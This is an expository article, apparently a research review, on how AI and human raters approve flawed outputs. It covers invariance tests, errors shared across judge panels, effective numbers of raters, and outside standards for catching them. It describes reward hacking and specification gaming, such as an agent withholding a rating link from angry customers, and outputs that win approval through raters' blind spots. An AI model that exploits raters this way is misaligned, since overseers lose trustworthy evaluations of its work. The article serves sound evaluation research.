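# Detecting rater exploits that invariance tests miss

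## What invariance tests check and which errors they cannot see

Developers of AI systems use ratings both to train their models and to evaluate them. A rater, which may be a person or another AI model, reads an output and approves or rejects it, scores it out of ten, or compares it with another output and picks one. The best-known use in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. AI models now do much of the rating. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) notes that AI judges score benchmarks, select training data, supply reward signals and help decide whether a model goes into use.

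All of this assumes that high ratings go with high quality. A rater exploit is an output, or a feature of outputs, that wins approval through a weakness in the rater's judgment rather than through quality. For example, a confident tone is an exploit if the rater mistakes confidence for accuracy. Exploits can arise without anyone intending them, because training that rewards approval favours whatever earns it, whatever the reason.

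*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "specification gaming", a related term, for any action that scores highly although the model's developers or users did not intend it. In one of its test environments, a model plays a customer service agent instructed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The model games the specification if it omits the link more often for angry customers than for satisfied ones. Omitting the link changes which customers can rate the conversation but does not influence their judgment, as a rater exploit would.

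### Errors without an answer key

A rating error is easy to define for arithmetic, but most ratings concern essays, advice or explanations that have no answer key. For these, "error" needs a definition before anyone can count errors. A rater may approve a false claim, which is an error even if nobody involved has checked the facts. A rater may approve advice, act on it and regret the choice. Or a rater may give an approval they would withdraw if better informed, for instance on learning that a paragraph's source does not exist.

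A verdict can be an error in one of these senses but not in another. Accurate advice sometimes leads to a purchase the buyer regrets, and a regretted choice may still have been sensible given what anyone could have known at the time. Someone attached to a false claim may still approve it after seeing the correction, so whether better information would change a verdict depends on which information we imagine and how willing the rater is to use it. False claims are the most reliable basis for identifying errors when there is a fact to check. The other two senses are for usefulness and fit, where there often isn't one. In all three senses, the error depends on how the verdict relates to something else (the facts, the later outcome or the missing information), so it can't be identified from the verdict alone.

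### How an invariance test works

An invariance test checks whether a rater's verdict stays the same when something that should not matter changes. The tester may change the wording of the output, the order in which two candidates appear, or the rater's condition. For example, a person might rate the same essay once when fresh and again when tired, or an AI judge might read a note saying that most people prefer candidate B. The tester collects a verdict on the original and on every variation, then flags each output whose verdict changes. This requires no answer key, because two conflicting verdicts cannot both be right if the change really was irrelevant. A flag then proves that the rater made an error, but it does not show which verdict is wrong.

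Chance complicates the reading of the flags, because AI judges can contradict themselves on identical requests. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. (The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower.) Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, deal with this by sending every original prompt twice. Let CR be the share of verdicts that survive plain repetition and RR the share that survive the change under test. The effect of the change is then what remains after subtracting the chance flips:

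E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

A judge that repeats 95% of its verdicts but keeps 80% when the answers swap places has an excess (E) of 15 points. Lukassen and colleagues call the excess a bias only when the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 5 points.

The tester also has to judge correctly which changes should not affect the score, and that depends on the scoring criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that formatting may be irrelevant to faithfulness (whether a summary sticks to its source) but bears directly on professionalism. Extra relevant detail should lower a score for concision and can raise one for coverage. Some cases are doubtful even under a fixed criterion. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators whether various edits made a scientific sentence claim more than its evidence allows. The annotators agreed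 almost perfectly about changes of format, register and clause order. For edits that only elaborated on a phrase, their pairwise agreement was 0.404, and the researchers dropped those edits from the test.

### Order, framing and tone in current AI judges

Order is the most familiar of these effects, and in some tests it has nearly disappeared. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping two answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance in two older judges used in a 2024 benchmark, compared with at most 6 in five language models from 2026. Order still matters in other recent tests. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates order effects from judgments of summaries, and its estimate is close to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but far from zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. In 794 of the 908 comparisons where order affected Haiku's choice, it picked the second summary in both orders. In *Tampered ML*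 (2026), judges compare a research design with a copy that contains a planted flaw, and they often pick the sound design in only one order. When they do pick it, the more capable models name the flaw in their reasoning over 86% of the time. So a judge may be able to spot the flaw and still give a verdict that depends on which design it reads first.

Framing effects come from the wording of the question put to the rater. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models opposite questions about the same text, such as whether a response is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent rater says yes to only one. Across four tasks, the share of contradictory answer pairs ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The Llama models tended to answer yes to both questions, and OpenAI's models no to both.

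Tone still affects verdicts a good deal. Lukassen and colleagues tested ordinary language models and eight typed decision models, which are judges that are cheap to run, return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The language models of 2026 were no less sensitive to tone than the older ones. Some of the changed verdicts may be legitimate, since an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear.

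Their experiment with invented citations shows how such a test can mislead its designer. The typical decision model marked an answer down for containing an invented citation, so its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was added to the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was added to the better one. A tester who had added citations only to the worse answers would have mistaken this bias for good judgment.

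### Stability is not correctness

Invariance tests find real faults, but they miss errors that do not depend on anything the tester varies. Suppose a rater approves an output because of a false belief, and none of the changes affects that belief. The rater makes the same mistake on every version, so the output passes. An exploit that keeps its approval under every change in the test is called a framing-robust exploit. Since a sound output also keeps its approval, the test cannot distinguish the two. A steady verdict shows that the rater is reliable, but a rater can be reliable and still wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high.

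Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which no disturbance can change. A judge that returns the same verdict whatever it reads would likewise pass every invariance test. They also prove, more generally, that a judge with any given degree of invariance can have any degree of sensitivity to changes that should matter, so a high invariance score puts no lower bound on sensitivity. The proof is elementary, as they say, and it leaves open whether real judges resemble the thermometer.

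Their measurements suggest that real judges tend that way. Seven AI judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The verdicts correctly stayed the same under 94.5% of the edits that left the claim unchanged, but they changed under only 31.9% of the edits that made the claim overreach. Deleting a hedge, such as turning "may improve" into "improves", changed the verdict about one time in five. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in an older model, GPT-4o. The study removed key details of method from 508 accepted machine-learning papers and had GPT-4o review both versions. The soundness score did not fall significantly, but the presentation score did.

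An invented example shows what this does to a set of ratings. Raters have approved 200 answers, and a tester runs an invariance test on all of them. For 160 answers the approval is stable, and for 40 it flips under at least one change. An all-knowing observer could add how many answers in each group are wrong:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable approval | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Unstable approval | 24 | 16 | 40 |
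| All approved answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The test has some value, because 40% of the unstable answers are wrong, compared with 15% of the stable ones. But it exposes only 16 of the 40 errors. A developer who discards every unstable answer lowers the error rate from 20% to 15%, but loses 24 correct answers and keeps 24 wrong ones that have passed the test. The tester also sees only the totals of 160 stable and 40 unstable answers, which would be the same whether all the stable answers were correct or none were.

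Studies of real AI judges also show that consistency is informative but leaves many errors undetected. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compares four AI judges with the reference verdicts of JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired answers. When a judge kept its choice after the answers were reordered, it matched the reference 60–69% of the time, compared with 47–51%, about chance, when its choice flipped. By the benchmark's standard, 31–40% of the stable verdicts were therefore still wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), by Norman, Rivera and Hughes, adds that a judge's high agreement with itself on repeated requests often hides a severe order effect, so a judge can pass one consistency check and fail another.

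*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how many errors occur among stable answers. Despite the title, the models it tested, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions rather than rating others' answers. The questions came from three multiple-choice professional finance exams and a set of calculation problems over financial tables, with 200 from each of the four sources. Another model altered each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, paraphrasing, translating or inserting irrelevant text, and made three versions for each type of change. For each question and type of change, the researchers scored the agreement among the answers to the original and its variants from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as consistent.

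This gave 23,170 observations, and the model's answer was wrong in 2,014 of them. Of those errors, 1,213 (60%) were consistent, so a filter that kept only consistent answers would not remove them. Of the consistent answers, 5.8% were wrong, compared with 34% of the inconsistent ones, so the filter would cut the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also emphasize that the model gave the identical wrong answer every time in 77.7% of the consistent errors, which they interpret as a sign of a fixed preference. But the figure may not reflect stubbornness alone, since the 942 cases behind it exactly match the number of consistent errors on the three multiple-choice exams.

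The other 271 are all the consistent errors on the calculation problems, so the split may only reflect that a model can write the same number in several ways.

The finance exam result covers one field and concerns answering rather than rating. It carries over to judges only if a model that holds a false belief when answering also applies it when grading. Earlier work on finance questions, cited by Zhang and colleagues, gives some reason to expect this. In that work, AI judges without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on the questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how closely ten models' checking of their own output matched their writing. The more consistent models reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. An association across ten models in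 one field is weak evidence for a general rule, but it counts against using consistency to pick the safer model.

### Whether more variations would close the gap

An exploit is framing-robust only relative to a list of changes, and a longer list can flag an error that a shorter one missed. Defenders of invariance tests can therefore argue, with some justification, that the list was too short. The results of Zhang and colleagues leave room for this argument because they scored each kind of change separately. An answer that survived paraphrasing counted as consistent there even if it failed in translation, and they do not report how many errors survived all ten kinds of change together. They counter that a stricter threshold hardly helps, since raising it from 0.5 to 1 only reduces the share of observations that are both consistent and wrong from 7.2% to 5.05%. The drop is small largely because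 of how the scale works. With four answers, a single dissenting answer already lowers the score to 0.59, and no score between 0.59 and 1 is possible.

The supply of variations is no longer a bottleneck either. In an evaluator stress test, a developer runs a battery of such checks on a judge before relying on it. Ludwick and Hsiao built an AI agent that designs the battery to suit the judge. Across five scoring criteria, the agent produced 108 usable kinds of test, compared with seven from a fixed library written by people, and it exposed faults under all five criteria.

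An invariance test changes an output without changing its quality, so whatever made the output wrong is still there in every version. If the rater's error comes from how the output looks, some change in appearance will probably change the rating eventually. But if the error comes from something the rater doesn't know, prefers to believe, or can't check at the time, changing the appearance doesn't affect the cause. The rater can accept the same false claim in every paraphrase, so testing more paraphrases doesn't reveal the error.

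A tester can instead change the substance by planting a flaw and checking that the score drops. This is a directional test, and the batteries of Ludwick and Hsiao and of Li and colleagues both contain some. Such tests show whether a rater reacts to the kinds of flaws planted, but somebody has to know that the edit made the output worse. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide this because a model might share the judges' blind spot. A rater who catches planted flaws may also still misjudge an output whose flaws nobody planted.

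The same dependence shows up outside the rating of text. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes detectors for programs that collect reward in games and simulations without doing the intended task. On episodes that experts had labelled, 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were right, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the cases. Some detectors compare the reward with the true objective, which is possible because experts had first written down that objective for each environment. A source of information about quality that, like this one, does not come from the ratings under test is an outside standard, which statisticians call an anchor.

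### Four wrong answers that stay stable

Errors that invariance tests miss can be ordinary. In each invented case below, the rater approves the answer, and approves it again after the tester rewords it, moves it to second place and repeats the test on another day.

- Answer A is a political essay that rests on an invented statistic flattering to one group. A rater who belongs to the group finds the figure believable and does not look it up. Plainer prose or a different position on the page leaves the figure where it was.
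- Answer B is a program that passes simple tests and fails on large inputs. The rater runs the simple tests. New variable names and tidier comments change nothing about how the program behaves, and only a large input would bring out the fault.
- Answer C is shopping advice that wrongly promises that a product will meet the buyer's need. When the rater reads it the product is still in the shop, and the advice is clear and friendly in every wording. The buyer learns the truth by using the thing.
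- Answer D is a technical claim that rests on a mistake specialists share. Here the rater may be an expert with plenty of time who checks every step. The check comes out in favour of the claim because the expert learned the same mistake, and asking a more careful colleague from the same field would not help.

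## Why agreement among raters cannot reveal a shared error

When raters make different mistakes, asking several of them and treating disagreement as a warning can catch one rater's mistake. This fails on Answer D, the technical claim built on a mistake that specialists share, because five specialists who learned the same mistake will all approve it. A little algebra shows how general this failure is and what information would expose the error.

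### Shared error and own error

Suppose J raters score the same output, and write the score of rater j as

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

Here q is the true quality of the output, c is the error all the raters make on it (the shared error), and uⱼ is the error only rater j makes (the rater's own error). For Answer D, c is large and positive. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies this model to panels of AI judges, but the algebra is the same for people. The model assumes that both kinds of error average to zero over the possible outputs for a task, and that the raters' own errors are equally large on average and unrelated to each other and to the shared error. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how large the errors are.

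The panel's average score is q + c + ū, where ū is the mean of the own errors, so the error of the average is c + ū. Unrelated own errors partly cancel, and averaging J of them divides their variance by J. The shared error is the same in every score, so averaging leaves it at full size:

Var(average error) = Var(shared) + Var(own)/J

Disagreement is the squared distance of each score from the panel's average, averaged over the raters. Subtracting the average from rater j's score removes both q and c, since each appears in full in both, and leaves only uⱼ − ū. Because ū already contains a 1/J share of uⱼ, the variance of this difference is slightly smaller than Var(own):

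Expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(own)

The shared error does not appear in the second formula. Take five raters with Var(own) = 1, and let the shared error grow:

| Var(shared) | Var(own) | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

The average becomes much less trustworthy, but the raters disagree exactly as much as before. Even a hundred raters would only reduce the variance of the average error from 4.2 to 4.01. High disagreement can be just as misleading. Five raters with no shared error and Var(own) = 10 have an expected disagreement of 8, ten times that of the panels in the table, but the variance of their average error is only 2.

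### Why the scores cannot separate error from quality

Disagreement is only one statistic, and a cleverer one might seem able to find the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further information. Choose any quantity h that varies from output to output and averages zero over the possible outputs for the task. Add it to the quality and subtract it from the shared error:

(q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

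Suppose five raters all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and benefit from a shared error of 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so nothing computed from them, including the raters' correlations and disagreement, can distinguish the two. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of rater doesn't help, because both cases would produce the same scores for any number of raters.

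To choose between the two accounts, a developer needs either an outside standard or a further assumption about the errors. *CARE* (2026) uses the second approach, modeling the judges' scores as the combined result of hidden quality and confounders, which often track length, style or readability. If its assumptions about how these influences combine hold, it can recover quality without an answer key.

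CARE is easy to apply, but its results are only as good as its assumptions. A bias toward long answers may leave a recognizable pattern in the scores, but a false belief shared by all the judges may not. When Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining five reward models on school maths problems, CARE selected correct answers no more often than the plain average did. The comparison used 120 test problems and an answering model that solved only about 3% of them, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

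### Selecting the best of K outputs

Shared error does more damage when a developer uses ratings to select outputs. In best-of-K selection, a model writes K candidate answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score. A candidate can come first because it is good or because the raters overrate it. The largest positive error tends to grow with the number of candidates, so the winner's score tends to overstate its quality. Averaging across a panel reduces the part of this overstatement that comes from each rater's own errors. Shared error remains in the average, so selection can still favor candidates that benefit from it.

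Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the effect. Leave aside any constant that raises the scores of all candidates for a task equally, since it cannot change which one wins. The expected overstatement for the winner is then at most

√(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm and v describes the spread of the average error. For normally distributed errors, v is simply the variance of that error. With 100 candidates, the limit is 3.3 for the first panel in the table and 6.2 for the second, although the two panels disagree equally. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 triples log K, so it multiplies the limit by √3, or about 1.7.

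The logarithm comes from a short argument. Let zₖ be the panel's error on candidate k. For any positive λ, exp(λ × the largest error) is at most the sum of the K terms exp(λzₖ). By the assumption about the errors, each term has an expected value of at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ limits the expected largest error to (log K)/λ + λv/2, and choosing λ to minimize this limit gives √(2v log K). The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error, so the same limit applies to its expected value.

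This assumption is that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution would allow. The candidates do not have to be independent of each other. But a rare exploit that earns an enormous score could violate the assumption, and then the limit no longer holds.

The formula also gives only an upper limit, and in simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of it. A second result shows that picking the winner instead of the truly best candidate loses at most twice that limit in quality. Simulated losses never exceeded 12% of this second limit.

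Training is a harder case than selection. The limit still holds when each new candidate depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centred on zero given that history. Afrin and Shihab say this condition can fail when the model being trained changes along with the search. There is clear reason to expect this failure in RLHF, because it rewards the model for highly rated outputs, including those rated too highly.

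Averaging is still worth doing. On the school maths problems, choosing answers by the average score of all five reward models, rather than by the score of one, raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also reduced the overstatement.

### The effective number of raters

The effective number of raters expresses the cost of shared error as a head count. For k raters it is

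k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the mean correlation between the errors of two raters. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the effective number is k. If they always err together, ρ is 1 and the whole panel is worth one rater. In the earlier model, ρ is the shared part of the total error variance, so the two panels of five have correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 and are worth 1.7 and 1.2 raters. As a panel grows, its effective number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. The formula uses correlations between errors, which nobody can calculate without some standard of what the right answers were.

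In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The mean error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where judges with the same individual accuracies erred independently, the majority vote was right on about 94%.

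All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Judges of this accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer if their errors were independent, but these nine did so on 29 pairs. On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels.

Agreement was informative, since accuracy fell to 63.1% on the pairs where at least one judge dissented. A developer who checked all 681 of these pairs, out of 1,000, would find about 251 of the majority vote's 280 errors but would miss the 29 on which the panel was unanimous.

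Kohli's further tests suggest that invariance tests can miss these shared errors. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' answers all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

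People did better on the same measure. Kohli estimated an effective number of 5.8 for ten simulated human annotators on this task, and of 4.8 and 4.0 on two related tasks where the AI panel reached 2.4 and 2.5. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli drew the simulated annotators' labels from the same 100 labels that supplied the answer key. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, the answer key treats their misreading as correct and hides the shared error. The AI judges are also marked wrong when they reject a doubtful majority label. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where people disagreed most.

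Larger panels and newer models give similar results. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) put 32 judges on the same three tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The number depends on what counts as an error. When they compared the panel's spread of answers with the full spread of human answers instead of the top label, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.75 human draws. A measure of how varied the judges' errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5. Reordering the options changed some answers, but in 86 of 91 comparisons the errors in the changed answers still coincided with the other judges' errors more than they would have if the changes had been unrelated.

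Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent frontier models along with small open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The judges had to pick the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferences:

| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
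| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The frontier models made few errors, but their errors tended to fall on the same pairs. Adding much weaker judges doubled the effective number of judges, but the larger panel was less accurate than the best three. The effective number therefore measures how redundant a panel is, and a redundant panel of accurate judges can still be the better choice.

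A low average correlation among judges doesn't rule out a shared error, because the average can hide a small group whose shared errors decide the vote. In a constructed test, Hossain and colleagues took answer pairs where a subgroup of judges with a position bias favoured the answer labelled correct, and reversed the labels so that the subgroup was wrong together. With 20% of the labels reversed, the correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the implied effective number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet only 79% of the decisions were right on pairs where at least three-quarters of the judges agreed.

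### When a panel beats a single judge

Earlier work found that panels of varied models outperform a single judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then a common choice of judge. The panel matched human verdicts better on three sets of factual questions, at about a seventh of the cost. On the first set, its agreement with people was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

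Kohli attributes the apparent conflict to the earlier study comparing its panel with the average judge, but that study, by Verga and colleagues, reports every member separately. The panel narrowly beat its best member on two of the three question sets, lost to Haiku on the third, and beat every member at ranking chatbots. A better explanation starts from the variance formula.

A single rater's error has variance Var(shared) + Var(own), and the average of a panel of J such raters has error variance Var(shared) + Var(own)/J. So the panel beats its typical member whenever own errors exist, however large the shared error is, but it may not beat its best member. Suppose Var(shared) is 1 and four of five raters have an own-error variance of 1, while the fifth is careful and has 0.1. The panel's average has an error variance of 1.16, but the careful rater has 1.1. Kohli's best judges also beat the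 panel on two of the three sentence tasks. In the study by Verga and colleagues, GPT-4 did not beat the panel. On the first question set, it agreed with people less than any panel member did, and an instruction not to "overthink" raised its score only to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three members.

The task matters too. On the factual questions in Verga and colleagues' study, the judges saw a reference answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer contained it. A judge that is given the right answer can rely less on its own beliefs, which are a likely source of shared error. This may also explain a result from German law exams that *GPBam* (2026) cites. When the models received the full grading context, pooling three of them produced marks closer to the experts' than the best single model's marks were.

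Panels also have a practical advantage, because finding the best judge requires labelled examples. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether summaries stuck to their sources but one of the weakest judges of whether they were complete. On one task, a plain average of the judges scored 0.58, the best single judge 0.63, and a panel with fitted weights 0.65. A developer who can't tell which judge is best may reasonably prefer the average.

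Labels make it possible to choose a better panel. Li, Yu and Li started with the most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with weaker but less redundant models. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the errors more varied. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so gains on new items may be smaller.

Averaging similar judges does not remove an error they share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) treats the scores of judges and people as directions and measures the angle between them. Going from one judge to an average of five narrowed the angle by 7.6 to 9.5 degrees. On one scoring criterion, though, the five-judge average was still about 80 degrees from the human direction, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. Adding similar judges on that criterion only brings the average closer to their shared error.

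### A noisy standard looks like shared error

An outside standard has errors of its own. Suppose a developer measures each rater against a standard that gives q + n, where n is the standard's error. Rater j's measured error is then

rⱼ − (q + n) = c + uⱼ − n

The term −n is the same for every rater, so it looks just like a shared error. If n is unrelated to the raters' errors, it adds its full variance to that of the average error and leaves disagreement unchanged. For example, if the variance of a panel's average error is 1.2 and the standard's error variance is 3, the measured variance is 4.2. A perfect standard would give the same result for the second panel in the first table, which is much worse.

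Li, Yu and Li show the effect with real labels. When they estimated the human standard for one task from 5 labels per item instead of 100, the measured variety of the judges' errors fell from 4.24 to 3.35, although the judges' answers had not changed.

Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two standards. Let e be the panel's average error, and let n₁ and n₂ be the errors of the standards. The developer measures e − n₁ against the first standard and e − n₂ against the second, multiplies the two results for each output and averages the products over many outputs. Multiplying out gives

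(e − n₁)(e − n₂) = e² − e·n₁ − e·n₂ + n₁·n₂

If the two standards' errors are unrelated to each other and to the raters' errors, the last three terms average zero, leaving the average of e², which is the true variance of the panel's error. In simulations where the true variance was 0.625, the method came within 0.002 of it at every noise level, while using a single standard overstated it by roughly the variance of that standard's noise.

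The result holds only if the errors are unrelated. If the two standards share an error, n₁·n₂ no longer averages zero and the raters look worse than they are. If the standards make the same mistake as the raters, the raters look better than they are. In the extreme case, both standards contain exactly the raters' shared error c, so subtraction removes it and the panel's variance appears to be 0.2 instead of its true 1.2. This can easily happen when a developer uses one language model to check others.

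Evidence from real standards is limited. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as standards, and the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The two models tended to rank open-ended answers in opposite orders, so they can't both be good guides to quality on those prompts. Afrin and Shihab recommend standards that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. They tried that combination on the maths problems, but 80 pairs of answers gave a guarantee too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

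### Five sources of outside information

A useful standard therefore has to differ from the raters in whatever causes their shared error. Five checks do this, each using a different source. One compares raters with different identities or beliefs, since other people may find the invented statistic in Answer A harder to believe. Another uses gold items, which have a known answer, such as the correct result for the large input that breaks the program in Answer B. A third uses later outcomes, such as what the buyer in Answer C discovers by using the product.

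Expert adjudication adds knowledge, though for Answer D the adjudicator would have to be someone who had not learned the specialists' mistake. A critic model gives the rater a counterargument to check that they would not have thought of alone.

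## Comparing raters with different identities or prior beliefs

Raters approve of Answer A, the political essay, however it is worded, because its invented statistic makes their own group look good. Comparing their verdicts with those of people outside the group may reveal the error. This check keeps the output the same and changes who rates it, whereas an invariance test changes the presentation or the rater's condition.

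A small extension of the shared-error model shows what such a comparison can find. Let c₁ and c₂ be the errors that the members of two groups share on an output, and let v₁ and v₂ be the parts of their scores that reflect what each group values. Apart from chance, each group's average score is the quality q plus that group's c and v. Subtracting one average from the other leaves

Gap = (c₁ − c₂) + (v₁ − v₂)

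Quality cancels out of the gap between the two groups' ratings, so the gap can't show which group is closer to the truth. An error that both groups make to the same extent also cancels out. The gap may come entirely from differences in values, in which case neither group has made an error.

Suppose 100 people from each group rate Answer A and Answer B, the program that fails on large inputs:

| | Group 1 approves | Group 2 approves | Gap | Standard error |
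|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 85% | 45% | 40 points | 6.1 points |
| Answer B | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 5.8 points |

The standard error of the gap is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p is a group's approval share and n is its number of raters. The gap for Answer A is more than six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For Answer B, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −9 to 13 points. Both groups run the same simple tests on the program, and their politics doesn't affect the results.

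### Identity and prior belief

Raters differ in identity, such as their politics, culture or profession, and in prior belief, such as how often they expect the AI system to be right. Researchers can recruit raters by identity but can't assign it. Nurses and engineers, for example, also differ in age, schooling and pay, so researchers can't tell which of these differences produced a gap in their ratings. Researchers can assign a belief, though, by telling a random half of the raters that the system is right 50% of the time and the other half that it is right 95% of the time. Any gap beyond chance between the two halves' ratings then comes from what the raters heard.

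This comparison is close to an invariance test, since people are randomly assigned to be one kind of rater or another. Belief deserves separate treatment because it can change how closely a rater checks an output. A rater who expects errors might try a large input on Answer B, which no rewording of the program would prompt them to do.

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) varied what people believed about an AI model's accuracy. People examined faces with advice from a model that was right 60% or 90% of the time, and the researchers described its accuracy either truthfully or falsely, with 50 people in each of the four conditions. People agreed with the 90% model less often when told it was only 60% accurate. They still agreed with it more than with the model that really was 60% accurate, so the description affected their trust but didn't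 replace their own judgment of the advice.

Raters' experience with an assistant may not give them the belief a researcher intended. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they did not learn to trust the helpful assistant more. It persuaded them 38% of the time, compared with 48% for the assistant that was always wrong. Researchers who find no gap between belief groups should therefore check that the groups hold different beliefs.

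Raters' prior beliefs can also affect their judgments. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Whether the first three figures were correct or wrong made no difference to how people judged the next seven, but their general attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier for 1,230 of them, did. Sceptics were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Experts had established the right answer for each table, so these were differences in error rather than taste.

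However, suspicion doesn't make up for missing knowledge. Raters overall caught 82% of the figures with altered digits but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules. The study measured raters' attitudes rather than assigning them, so some other trait of sceptical raters may explain part of their advantage.

### Differential item functioning

A raw gap between two groups of raters can come from one group being stricter about everything. Differential item functioning, a method from test theory (the statistics of exams), removes this effect. It compares students from two groups who have the same overall ability to see whether one group still does worse on a particular question. For example, a maths problem about yacht racing might be harder for students who have never seen a yacht, even if they are equally good at maths.

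For ratings, raters take the place of the students, outputs take the place of the questions, and a rater's general tendency to approve takes the place of ability. One simple version of the model is

log odds that rater j approves output n = θₙ − αⱼ − βₙ

Here θₙ is how much the output appeals to raters in general, αⱼ is the strictness of rater j, and βₙ is group 2's extra reluctance towards this output (zero for group 1). The analyst estimates each rater's strictness from the other outputs they rated, then tests whether βₙ differs from zero.

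The adjustment can change the verdict on Answer A. The odds of approval are 85 to 15 in group 1 and 45 to 55 in group 2, so they are 6.9 times as high in group 1 (95% interval 3.5 to 13.6). If both groups approve other outputs equally often, that whole ratio is specific to Answer A. But suppose group 1 approves 80% of other outputs, group 2 approves 50%, and strictness varies little within each group. The difference in general strictness then accounts for a ratio of 4, which leaves 6.9/4 = 1.7 specific to Answer A. Even if the factor of 4 is exact, the interval is now 0.9 to 3.4, so the 40-point gap is no longer good evidence that anything is unusual about Answer A.

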